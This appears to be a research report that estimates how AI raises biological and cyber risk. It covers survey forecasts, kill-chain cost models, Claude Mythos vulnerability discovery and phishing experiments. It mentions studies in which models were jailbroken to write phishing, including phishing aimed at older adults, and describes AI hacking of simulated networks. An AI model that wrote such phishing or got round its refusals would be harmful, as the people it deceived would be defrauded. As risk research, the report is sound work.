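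*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the larger survey, also covers how safeguards might reduce the risk. The median expert thought the annual risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus. It would fall to 0.4% if the most capable AI models could not be downloaded and had safeguards against jailbreaking (getting around a model's refusals), and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. The forecast assumes that the safeguards work as intended, so it doesn't show how well real ones would perform.

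The experts' forecast was only about four times higher if half of non-experts could make a virus. In Righetti's formula, raising science graduates' laboratory success to 50% would alone multiply the total by about 12. Part of the difference arises because the survey's baseline included accidents and better-resourced attackers, which help for novices would affect less. The experts may also have thought that other obstacles would stop more of the people newly able to make a virus, or found it hard to adjust a very small probability by the right amount.

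### Whether to put numbers on rare terrorism

Some risk analysts think this kind of calculation is the wrong tool for terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that engineering methods are generally unjustified here because terrorists can gather information and compare their options before they act. Unlike a reactor valve, an attacker may wait for a defence to fail.

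For example, suppose a defence works on half of all days, and analysts who don't know which days give an attack a 50% chance of success. An attacker who can find out will strike only when the defence is down, and will succeed every time. Asking analysts to allow for what the attacker knows doesn't solve the problem if the attacker has information they lack. Brown and Cox say that attack probabilities estimated this way may be "worse than useless".

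The results are also almost impossible to check, since a decade without an epidemic would be likely whether the annual chance was 0.15% or 1.05%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts this with cybersecurity, where experts can consult decades of incident records. In biology, experts have to reason about attacks that have not happened, so the paper recommends training them in calibration and recruiting people who know about weapons programmes and biodefence as well as AI benchmarks.

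Righetti accepts much of this criticism. He notes that experts have used similar risk models of nuclear terrorism to reach very different conclusions, and he warned his reviewers against treating related stages as independent. His main reply is that decisions about AI already depend on assumptions about these factors, and that writing those assumptions down as numbers lets others see and dispute them. Anyone can change the values in an online version of his model.

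The reply is persuasive about disagreement among analysts. Without the numbers, it would be hard to notice how much of the increase depends on extra attempts, or how heavily the estimated effect of AI depends on how often PhDs would try. Shared evidence can also narrow disagreement. After the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey saw the trial's result and one another's estimates, their forecasts of outbreak risk moved closer together, though they could still be wrong.

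But the reply doesn't answer Brown and Cox, because a clear statement of what analysts believe can still leave out what an attacker knows. This problem is less serious when comparing the risk with and without AI, since some errors affect both estimates equally. It remains serious if AI changes which attacks people choose or helps them find weak defences. Righetti's six factors don't directly represent either effect.

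The estimate also leaves out states and organized groups. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson's complaint that AI companies and the researchers around them neglect these threats and focus too much on the lone virus terrorist. Righetti says that such threats need separate analysis and that his estimate may be a lower bound on total biological risk. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference.

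Better trials could narrow the range for laboratory success, and tests of existing defences could narrow the range for operational success. Righetti expects the share of people who try to be harder to pin down, though he thinks government agencies with private information may be able to estimate it better than outsiders.

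## Two published models of the stages of a cyberattack

A risk model for cyberattacks can start from real events, whereas there are almost no past biological attacks to count. Cybercriminals attack companies every day, and police, government agencies and security firms publish figures on the victims and losses. In 2025, Google DeepMind and the research organization SaferAI each published work based on real attacks. Google DeepMind looked for the stages where AI could save attackers the most effort, while SaferAI estimated annual damage in dollars, with and without AI.

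### Names for the stages

Security professionals commonly use two models of the stages of an attack. The cyber kill chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages: reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponization (preparing malicious software), delivery, exploitation (taking advantage of a flaw), installation, command and control (staying in contact with the compromised system) and actions on objectives, such as stealing data. MITRE ATT&CK, a more detailed catalogue based on observed attacks, lists 14 tactics (goals such as getting into a network) and many techniques for achieving each one. Attackers may skip tactics, repeat them or use them in a different order.

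These vocabularies describe how an attack proceeds, but not how many people attempt one or how much damage it does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises AI companies to add this information by writing scenarios that specify the attacker, the kill chain stages and the estimated impact, and that identify bottlenecks where AI could help the attacker.

### Where attacks cost the most

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 records of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks. The records show attempts to get help from AI, not successful attacks, and many involve early work such as researching a target. They include known hacking groups' use of Google's Gemini models, so they are weaker evidence about people who used other companies' models or whom Google never noticed.

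The Google DeepMind team used these records and databases of major incidents to choose seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service (flooding a service with traffic until it fails). They wanted attacks that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI, and they compare the selection to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Because they favoured attacks where AI was likely to help, the selection probably overstates how much AI helps with cyberattacks in general.

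To find the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten of Google's own security experts to estimate the working days and expenses that a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards without AI. They valued a year of work at $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost |
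|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, an attack would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. Making installation free instead would save only 3%. However, a costly stage may not be the one that stops most attempts. An attacker may spend months on software that then works reliably, or keep failing at a step that costs almost nothing to try. Attackers can also reuse software, which spreads its cost over many victims.

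The team then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges, each of which required finding a piece of text hidden in a test system. It solved 11: six of the ten easiest, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting flaws. These rates are consistent with 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges, so the two lowest probably reflect a single success each.

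Rodriguez and colleagues connect avoiding detection mainly with the installation and command-and-control stages, which together made up about 10% of the cost. Gemini therefore did best at a skill that could save attackers little. Its 30% result for malware was potentially more important, since weaponization was the most expensive stage.

They concluded that AI could make attackers faster and let them reach more targets, but that Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model, would not give them breakthrough abilities. They also said that evaluators had concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access to a system. That criticism doesn't depend on Gemini's score. They proposed a score for how much an AI model lowers the cost of attacks, but did not publish one for Gemini or estimate how many more attacks would follow from lower costs.

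### SaferAI's nine risk models

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated both the number of attacks and the damage. They modeled nine scenarios, from an amateur's phishing to espionage by a leading state. They started from Google DeepMind's seven kinds of attack but found that the list did not describe whole attacks. Phishing, for example, is only one step.

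Each risk model multiplies four factors:

*expected annual damage = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success*

As in the generic formula, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of passing each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The steps are ATT&CK tactics, and Murray and colleagues include only those whose failure would make the whole attack fail. In the model, each step either succeeds or fails completely. The baseline values describe attackers who get no real benefit from AI, and come mostly from data that is a few years old.

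Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to estimate AI's effect. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench tests whether AI can find, exploit or repair real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They assigned one benchmark to each factor, then asked experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step with an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. They asked similar questions about the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage.

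Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Each set consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their reasoning and repeated all the estimates. This took so much time that they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, created by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to take on different professional backgrounds. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their estimates with those of the human experts.

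They combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, as Righetti did. Each run used a single expert's estimates for every factor, so an expert who gave high estimates throughout would produce some very high totals. Mixing different experts' estimates within a run would have hidden much of the disagreement among the experts.

### Ransomware against small businesses

In the ransomware scenario, groups of about ten criminals target companies with 75 to 250 employees. They copy a company's data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom, threatening to publish the data if the company refuses.

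Murray and colleagues estimated the number of groups from a series of assumptions. They assumed that about 700 criminal affiliates use ransomware supplied by larger operations, and that 200 of these are groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of the 200 groups target companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of these break in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten, with a 90% range of 1 to 40.

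They had three estimates of how many attacks each group attempts in a year: 150 based on how much work it could handle, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on how often it would need a payment to stay motivated. They chose 200. The estimate of 350 also depends on the success rate, because there is little data on failed attacks. They took about 35 successes a year for a group of ten and divided by an assumed success rate of 10%. The 6.4% success rate in their finished model would have given about 550.

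The 6.4% chance of success is the product of the chances at nine uncertain steps, which range from 50% to 90%. A 74% chance at every step would give about the same result. Each successful attack causes $815,000 in damage, made up of $650,000 in recovery costs and an average ransom of $165,000, which assumes that 30% of victims pay $550,000. Multiplying the four factors gives about $102 million in damage a year.

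Murray and colleagues checked the ransom part, about $20 million, against a published total for all ransomware. If about 3,000 people work as affiliates and earn as much each as the 100 in the scenario, they would collect $600 million a year. The actual total in 2024 was $813 million. The model is therefore at least consistent with the total, though the check reuses the same guess about the number of affiliates.

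The next table compares the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with an AI that solves essentially everything in both benchmarks. All the AI-assisted values come from the simulated experts.

| Factor (most likely values) | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
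| Probability of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Average ransom, counting victims who don't pay | $165,000 | $211,000 | $186,000 |

Each success rate with AI is the product of the published values for the individual steps. Four steps keep their baseline values because attackers already succeed at them at least 85% of the time.

With the AI of October 2025, the number of groups rises by a factor of 1.20, attempts by 1.08, the success rate by 1.63 and damage by 1.12. Together, these factors multiply the expected damage by about 2.4. For an AI that solves both benchmarks, the same calculation gives about 5.3.

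These multipliers are rough because they use only the most likely values. In the simulation for the AI of October 2025, the 90% range for annual damage ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. The most common result was $103 million, but the average was much higher because the distribution was very lopsided. The baseline of $102 million comes from a simple multiplication, so its similarity to the most common result doesn't show that AI makes no difference.

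### Where the experts disagreed

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas the number of attackers has no such limit.

They also disagreed on two questions about how criminals would behave, which better benchmark scores wouldn't settle. Some argued that new groups are kept out of ransomware by their need for money and the trust of an established operation, rather than by a lack of technical skill. Others thought new groups could manage without an established operation, especially in places with weak law enforcement. Some also expected AI to take over the slowest technical work and so allow many more attacks, while others thought groups would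 hold back to avoid attention.

Some answers also suggest that the task was confusing. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a value with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of difficulty.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the quantities are multiplied together, if the simulated experts' figures for groups, attempts and damage were each half the human ones, the total would be an eighth as large. The human experts did estimate much larger increases in total risk, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The multipliers of 2.4 and 5.3 above are therefore probably well below what the nine human experts would have given, though nobody knows whose estimates are closer to the truth.

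### Results across the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower for espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause, since the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

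For quantities, the simulation calculates an average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline for a quantity has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 0 to 80, which gives an average of 20. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 12 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the average falls to about 12. The model then shows a decrease even though the expert expects an increase. The same problem lowered individual factors in several other scenarios, so some of the seven increases may be too small.

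No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, although attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. AI also did not consistently help either amateurs or professionals more. These findings are at least a reason not to judge cyber risk by success rates alone.

### How well the benchmarks fit

With the AI of October 2025, the largest increase was in the amateur phishing scenario, even though neither benchmark includes social engineering (manipulating people). The simulated experts expected AI to help because it could already write personalized emails and gather information about targets. Their reasoning is plausible, but it relies on general knowledge about AI, and experiments with AI-written phishing are better evidence for it than either benchmark.

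The ransomware model has a similar mismatch. Murray and colleagues linked ransom size to Cybench because some of its tasks involve cryptography, and the quality of the ransomware's encryption might affect negotiations. They acknowledge that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

Converting a score into a level of difficulty also loses information. The best AI that Murray and colleagues knew of on BountyBench, a version of OpenAI's o3, had found five of the 47 flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. They added these ranks to get 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest flaws add up to 105, the closest total that doesn't exceed 113, so they treated the AI as able to find those 14 and none of the harder ones. The AI had actually missed 12 of the 14 and found three much harder flaws. Their method probably understates the AI's ability if a few difficult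 flaws matter most to attackers, and overstates it if reliability on routine tasks matters more.

The scores are also out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, AI would be completing tasks about eight times as long in December 2026 as in October 2025. Two later models, including Claude Mythos Preview, were well above the trend. The last column of the table is therefore probably a better guide to current AI than the middle one. Even that column may be too low, because the method cannot register further improvement once a model solves everything in a benchmark.

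Other simplifications push the estimates up. In the risk models, attackers have unrestricted access to AI, and defenders don't respond to the new threat, for instance by using AI themselves.

The method also fails for attacks that have never happened, because multiplying a baseline of zero by any amount of uplift still gives zero. A report by Matthew van der Merwe, listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, considers a catastrophic attack on the US power grid, meaning one that blacks out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Records of ordinary cybercrime are little help in estimating the risk of an attack that large, much as the history of biological attacks is little help in estimating the risk of an epidemic.

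Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the models can still help with relative questions, such as which defences to strengthen first. That seems reasonable within a single scenario. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable because the simulated experts' narrow ranges distort some totals more than others.

### Asking about the outcome directly

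In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, a reader called Fabien doubts that experts should answer all these narrow questions. Fabien suggests instead describing an AI model to experts in detail and asking them how much damage they expect. Experts could then allow for effects that the formula leaves out, such as a surge of attacks once they become very profitable, or heavy spending on defence once losses mount. Fabien also objects that experts may agree on the narrow questions but disagree about the total. In that case they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a formula chosen by the organizers would hide this.

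The SaferAI team replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question leads each expert to imagine a different scenario. They cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question into parts improved the answers, though they aren't sure that this applies to their models. Separate factors also show where the risk comes from, unlike a single total. But the team concedes that treating the factors as independent is a limitation, and that the main limitation is probably the reliance on two benchmarks.

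The objection about profitable attacks is hard to answer within the current formula. In the ransomware example, AI raises the success rate by 63% and the number of attempts per group by only 8%. If higher profits led each group to make twice as many attempts, the total would nearly double again. The SaferAI team could add a link between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate its strength, and the team doubts they could do this well.

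The SaferAI team hopes to use both approaches and check the detailed estimates against the direct ones. This comparison would show where the estimates differ, but not which are more accurate. For common attacks such as ransomware, researchers could test accuracy by having one group of experts estimate the factors and another estimate the total, then comparing both forecasts with actual losses a year later.

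## Claude Mythos and the 2026 rise in software vulnerabilities

Risk models built on benchmarks rely on assumptions about what happens after an AI model gets better at hacking. Some of this could be observed in 2026, when AI models became much better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. Public records show what happened to many of those flaws afterwards. For a vulnerability to cause harm, someone has to find it, an attacker has to exploit it before the victim installs a fix, and the victim has to lose something as a result.

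### The announcement

On April 7, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Some of these vulnerabilities had survived decades of human review. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

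Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The plan was for defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

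The early partners mostly made ordinary computer software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis, notes that the main manufacturers of equipment for power grids, water treatment and factories did not seem to be among them. In October, Anthropic started a programme for defenders of industrial systems with 11 firms, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). That month, it also opened its strongest models to other qualified security professionals, with three levels of access.

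### Simulated networks with no defenders

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test one skill at a time, so the institute also used a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this.

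Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second simulation, of an industrial control system. In May, the institute tested a newer version, which completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Each version had only ten attempts at the company network, so the rise from three to six could easily be due to chance.

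Neither simulated network had active defenders or common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. These tests therefore measured technical success more fully than a benchmark does, but hardly measured the stage of getting past defences. The institute has since been building simulations with active defences.

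The results may also understate what the model could do. Its performance was still improving when it reached the institute's computing limit, so an attacker willing to use more computing power might have got further.

### The dispute over hype

Some security experts, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic wanted people to trust its results without seeing the details.

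Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, a working way to use the flaw. Earlier debate had often mixed up these two skills.

The evidence of a jump in exploit capability is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released without catastrophe. But some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

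The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 major organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The Decoder describes tests in which the security company XBOW found that GPT-5.5, given more time, often worked as well as Mythos Preview and cost less.

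Epoch AI's best counterexample is curl, a widely used and heavily checked open-source project whose developers had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in this area is probably a lower rate of false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. That could still be important, because people have to check what a model finds.

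### From a finding to a fix

Anthropic publishes counts for the part of the work that covers open-source software. The table shows the figures from its dashboard for November 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
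| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers look after a piece of open-source software, often as volunteers. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to them, with a warning that some might be false alarms, so each row isn't necessarily a subset of the one above it. Only 1,862 reports went through the usual review. Thousands of confirmed flaws may therefore still be unreported.

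Anthropic also keeps a ledger of individual findings, which looks worse. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 1,654 duplicates, and 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity calls the number of fixes a "staggering failure" and notes that it had risen by only 15 since September.

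*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the two counts differ because the dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while the ledger's 217 includes only entries with the status "fixed". *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 fixes in September. Fixing had not stalled, because the dashboard gained 208 fixes over the next two months, while the ledger gained 15. *Glasswing* also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its post with an advertisement for its own products.

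Fixing is slow even by the dashboard's figures. Between the two updates, maintainers published about 26 fixes a week, while the model produced about 1,500 new candidates a week. At 26 fixes a week, dealing with the 4,458 reports still open in November would take more than three years. The real backlog is smaller because some of those reports are duplicates or false alarms, but maintainers have to read the reports to find out which.

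The first delay is in checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identified the company's own capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. The new service lets maintainers request unreviewed reports, which they then have to check themselves. The lead maintainer of curl said that of 34 reports assessed or under assessment, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Anthropic's published rate of 94.2% valid findings covers only those that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates as valid.

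Next, someone has to design a fix. According to a news article reposted on longform.social, Anthropic said in May that several maintainers were short of capacity and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Large companies have more people for this work, but their fixes are harder to count. As Cornelißen points out, flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products don't appear in Anthropic's ledger, so the project may have done considerably more good than the ledger shows.

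Users then have to install the fix. Many organizations take weeks or months, and some never do it. IAPS cites a survey of 150 operators of industrial systems in which only 15% installed fixes at least monthly. About half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about half worried about interrupting their operations. A published fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw is in systems that don't have the fix yet.

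Anthropic now thinks secrecy protects an unfixed flaw for less time than it used to, because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) cuts the time before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. Shorter deadlines pressure maintainers to act, but if they can't keep up, attackers will learn of more flaws before a fix exists.

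### How many flaws attackers exploit

Researchers record publicly known vulnerabilities in a standard list called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by November 13, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to searches with AI. Anthropic's reports account for only 442 entries, or about 0.5%, so most of the increase comes from many other people and tools. Part of the increase is also administrative, because more organizations can now issue CVE entries than before, according to the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation.

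According to VulnCheck, the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 670 of 48,150 vulnerabilities and about 1,400 of 100,222. If the share is the same for this year's vulnerabilities, attackers have about twice as many to use.

That doubling is calculated from the percentage, and direct counts don't clearly confirm it. The Zero Day Clock shows 674 flaws newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026, including some published in earlier years. At that pace, the total would have reached about 880 by mid-November, well short of 1,400. Either exploitation rose sharply in the autumn, or VulnCheck's 1.4% applies to a broader set of flaws than those published this year.

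*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) describes VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year, which found that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication. That number held steady even as the total number of flaws rose. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers were known to have found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. By November, they had exploited two of Anthropic's 442 flaws, whereas a 1.4% rate would have meant about six.

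Timing partly explains these low numbers. In VulnCheck's data, the median delay between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited was 80 days in early 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 new vulnerabilities by the end of August, so roughly two-fifths of the year's total appeared later. None of these later vulnerabilities was 80 days old by mid-November. If the same delay applies to them, attackers have yet to exploit at least half of the ones they will eventually use.

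Other measures of the delay are much shorter. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). IAPS gives an average of 20 hours for April 2026, compared with 2.3 years in 2018. Averages for recent flaws are biased downward because they can't yet include flaws that will be exploited later. The firms probably also track different sets of flaws, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate of how long a typical organization has to install a fix.

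Attackers also exploit flaws without anyone noticing. In November, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records system. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began using five newly published flaws within 24 hours, and that VulnCheck eventually saw attacks on eight. On December 4, none of the eight was in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, so a count based on that catalogue alone would have missed them all.

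The growing total may also be good news, because when a developer finds a flaw, fixes it and publishes a record, the CVE count goes up and the software becomes safer. Garrity, who is harsh about Glasswing, thinks the evidence so far favours defenders because they are using AI to find flaws before attackers do. If so, the exploited share should eventually fall as defenders publish more flaws that attackers never had a chance to use. A share that holds steady while the total doubles supports this view less than a falling share would.

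### Whether harm has risen

Twice as many exploited flaws would not necessarily mean twice as many victims. Criminals who can already break into plenty of companies may switch to newer flaws rather than attack more companies, and one flaw in common software can affect more people than a hundred in obscure products.

The effect also depends on how well organizations keep up with fixes. In an invented example, a company uses software affected by seven exploited flaws a year and has a 10% chance of fixing each one late. If the delays are independent, the chance that at least one flaw stays open long enough for an attacker to use it is 52%. Doubling the number of flaws to 14 raises the chance to 77%. If the extra work also makes the company late 20% of the time, the chance rises to 96%. This illustrates why slow repair could matter more than the number of flaws.

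Data on breaches, ransomware payments and financial losses would be better evidence, but the 2026 figures are not yet conclusive. In its April announcement, Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, while acknowledging that it is hard to estimate. A 5% increase would add $25 billion, yet could easily be too small to detect given that uncertainty. Reports of individual AI-assisted intrusions show that such attacks happen, but not whether cybercrime as a whole has grown. IAPS has recommended that the US government set up a bureau of cyber statistics, partly to find out whether AI is measurably increasing incidents.

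Total losses would not be enough to identify the cause either, because they also depend on fraud, stolen passwords and the number of active criminals. Counting breaches by how the attacker got in would be more useful. If AI-driven discovery is causing harm, breaches that start with an exploited vulnerability should rise faster than other breaches, especially among organizations that are slow to install fixes.

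## AI-written phishing and losses from fraud

Many criminals don't need a software flaw, because they can persuade someone to hand over a password or send money. Phishing is doing this with messages that appear to come from a trustworthy sender. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, including $17.7 billion from fraud. If AI raised fraud losses by 5%, it would add about $885 million a year, even if it made no new kind of crime possible.

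### The experiment with 101 people

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues compared AI-written phishing with phishing by human experts. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails, but did not mention phishing or say that they would track clicks. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups.

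| Emails | Clicked the link | Consistent with |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% | 3 of 26 |
| Written by experts | 54% | 13 of 24 |
| Written by AI | 54% | 14 of 26 |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% | 14 of 25 |

The AI system, which mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked up each person online and wrote them an individual email for about four cents. Doing the same work by hand took about 34 minutes per person. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates.

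The experts sent one email to their whole group, and it did as well as the AI's individual emails. This worked because everyone had a university connection, and Heiding and colleagues doubt that it would work on a more varied audience. The groups were also small, so the matching 54% rates are compatible with the AI emails being up to about 28 percentage points better or worse than the experts' email.

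The click rates themselves may not apply elsewhere. People who have just signed up for targeted emails may be more willing to click on one. But only 60 of the 101 people clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the email.

### Older adults

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written phishing on 108 older volunteers in California. They sent 268 emails, up to three per person, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one.

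The study shows that AI-written phishing can fool older adults, but not that it works better than phishing written by people, because no comparison group received human-written emails. The lower click rate also does not mean that older people are harder to fool than students, because the emails and conditions were different. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

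Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 people as "compromised", but the link led to a page explaining the study, and nobody lost anything. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, told them he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

### A trial with 7,700 university staff

A much larger trial found that AI did worse than a human expert. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training.

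| Emails | Delivered | Clicked | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalized, written by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, AI personalization raised the click rate by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2 among people with information about them online. Czybik and colleagues conclude that it almost triples the rate, but they sent personalized emails only to these people and most of the generic emails to people without information online, who clicked less often. The lower estimate instead uses as its baseline the roughly 600 people with information online who received generic emails. Averaging the published click rates for this group gives about 7% for the AI's generic email and 5% for the human one.

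A researcher who specializes in security wrote the most successful emails, spending seven minutes on each. The AI emails came from small models that the team ran on its own hardware. In a brief test, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the recipients, so current models might close some of the gap, but this trial did not measure that. The university had warned its staff to expect phishing, which probably lowered all the rates.

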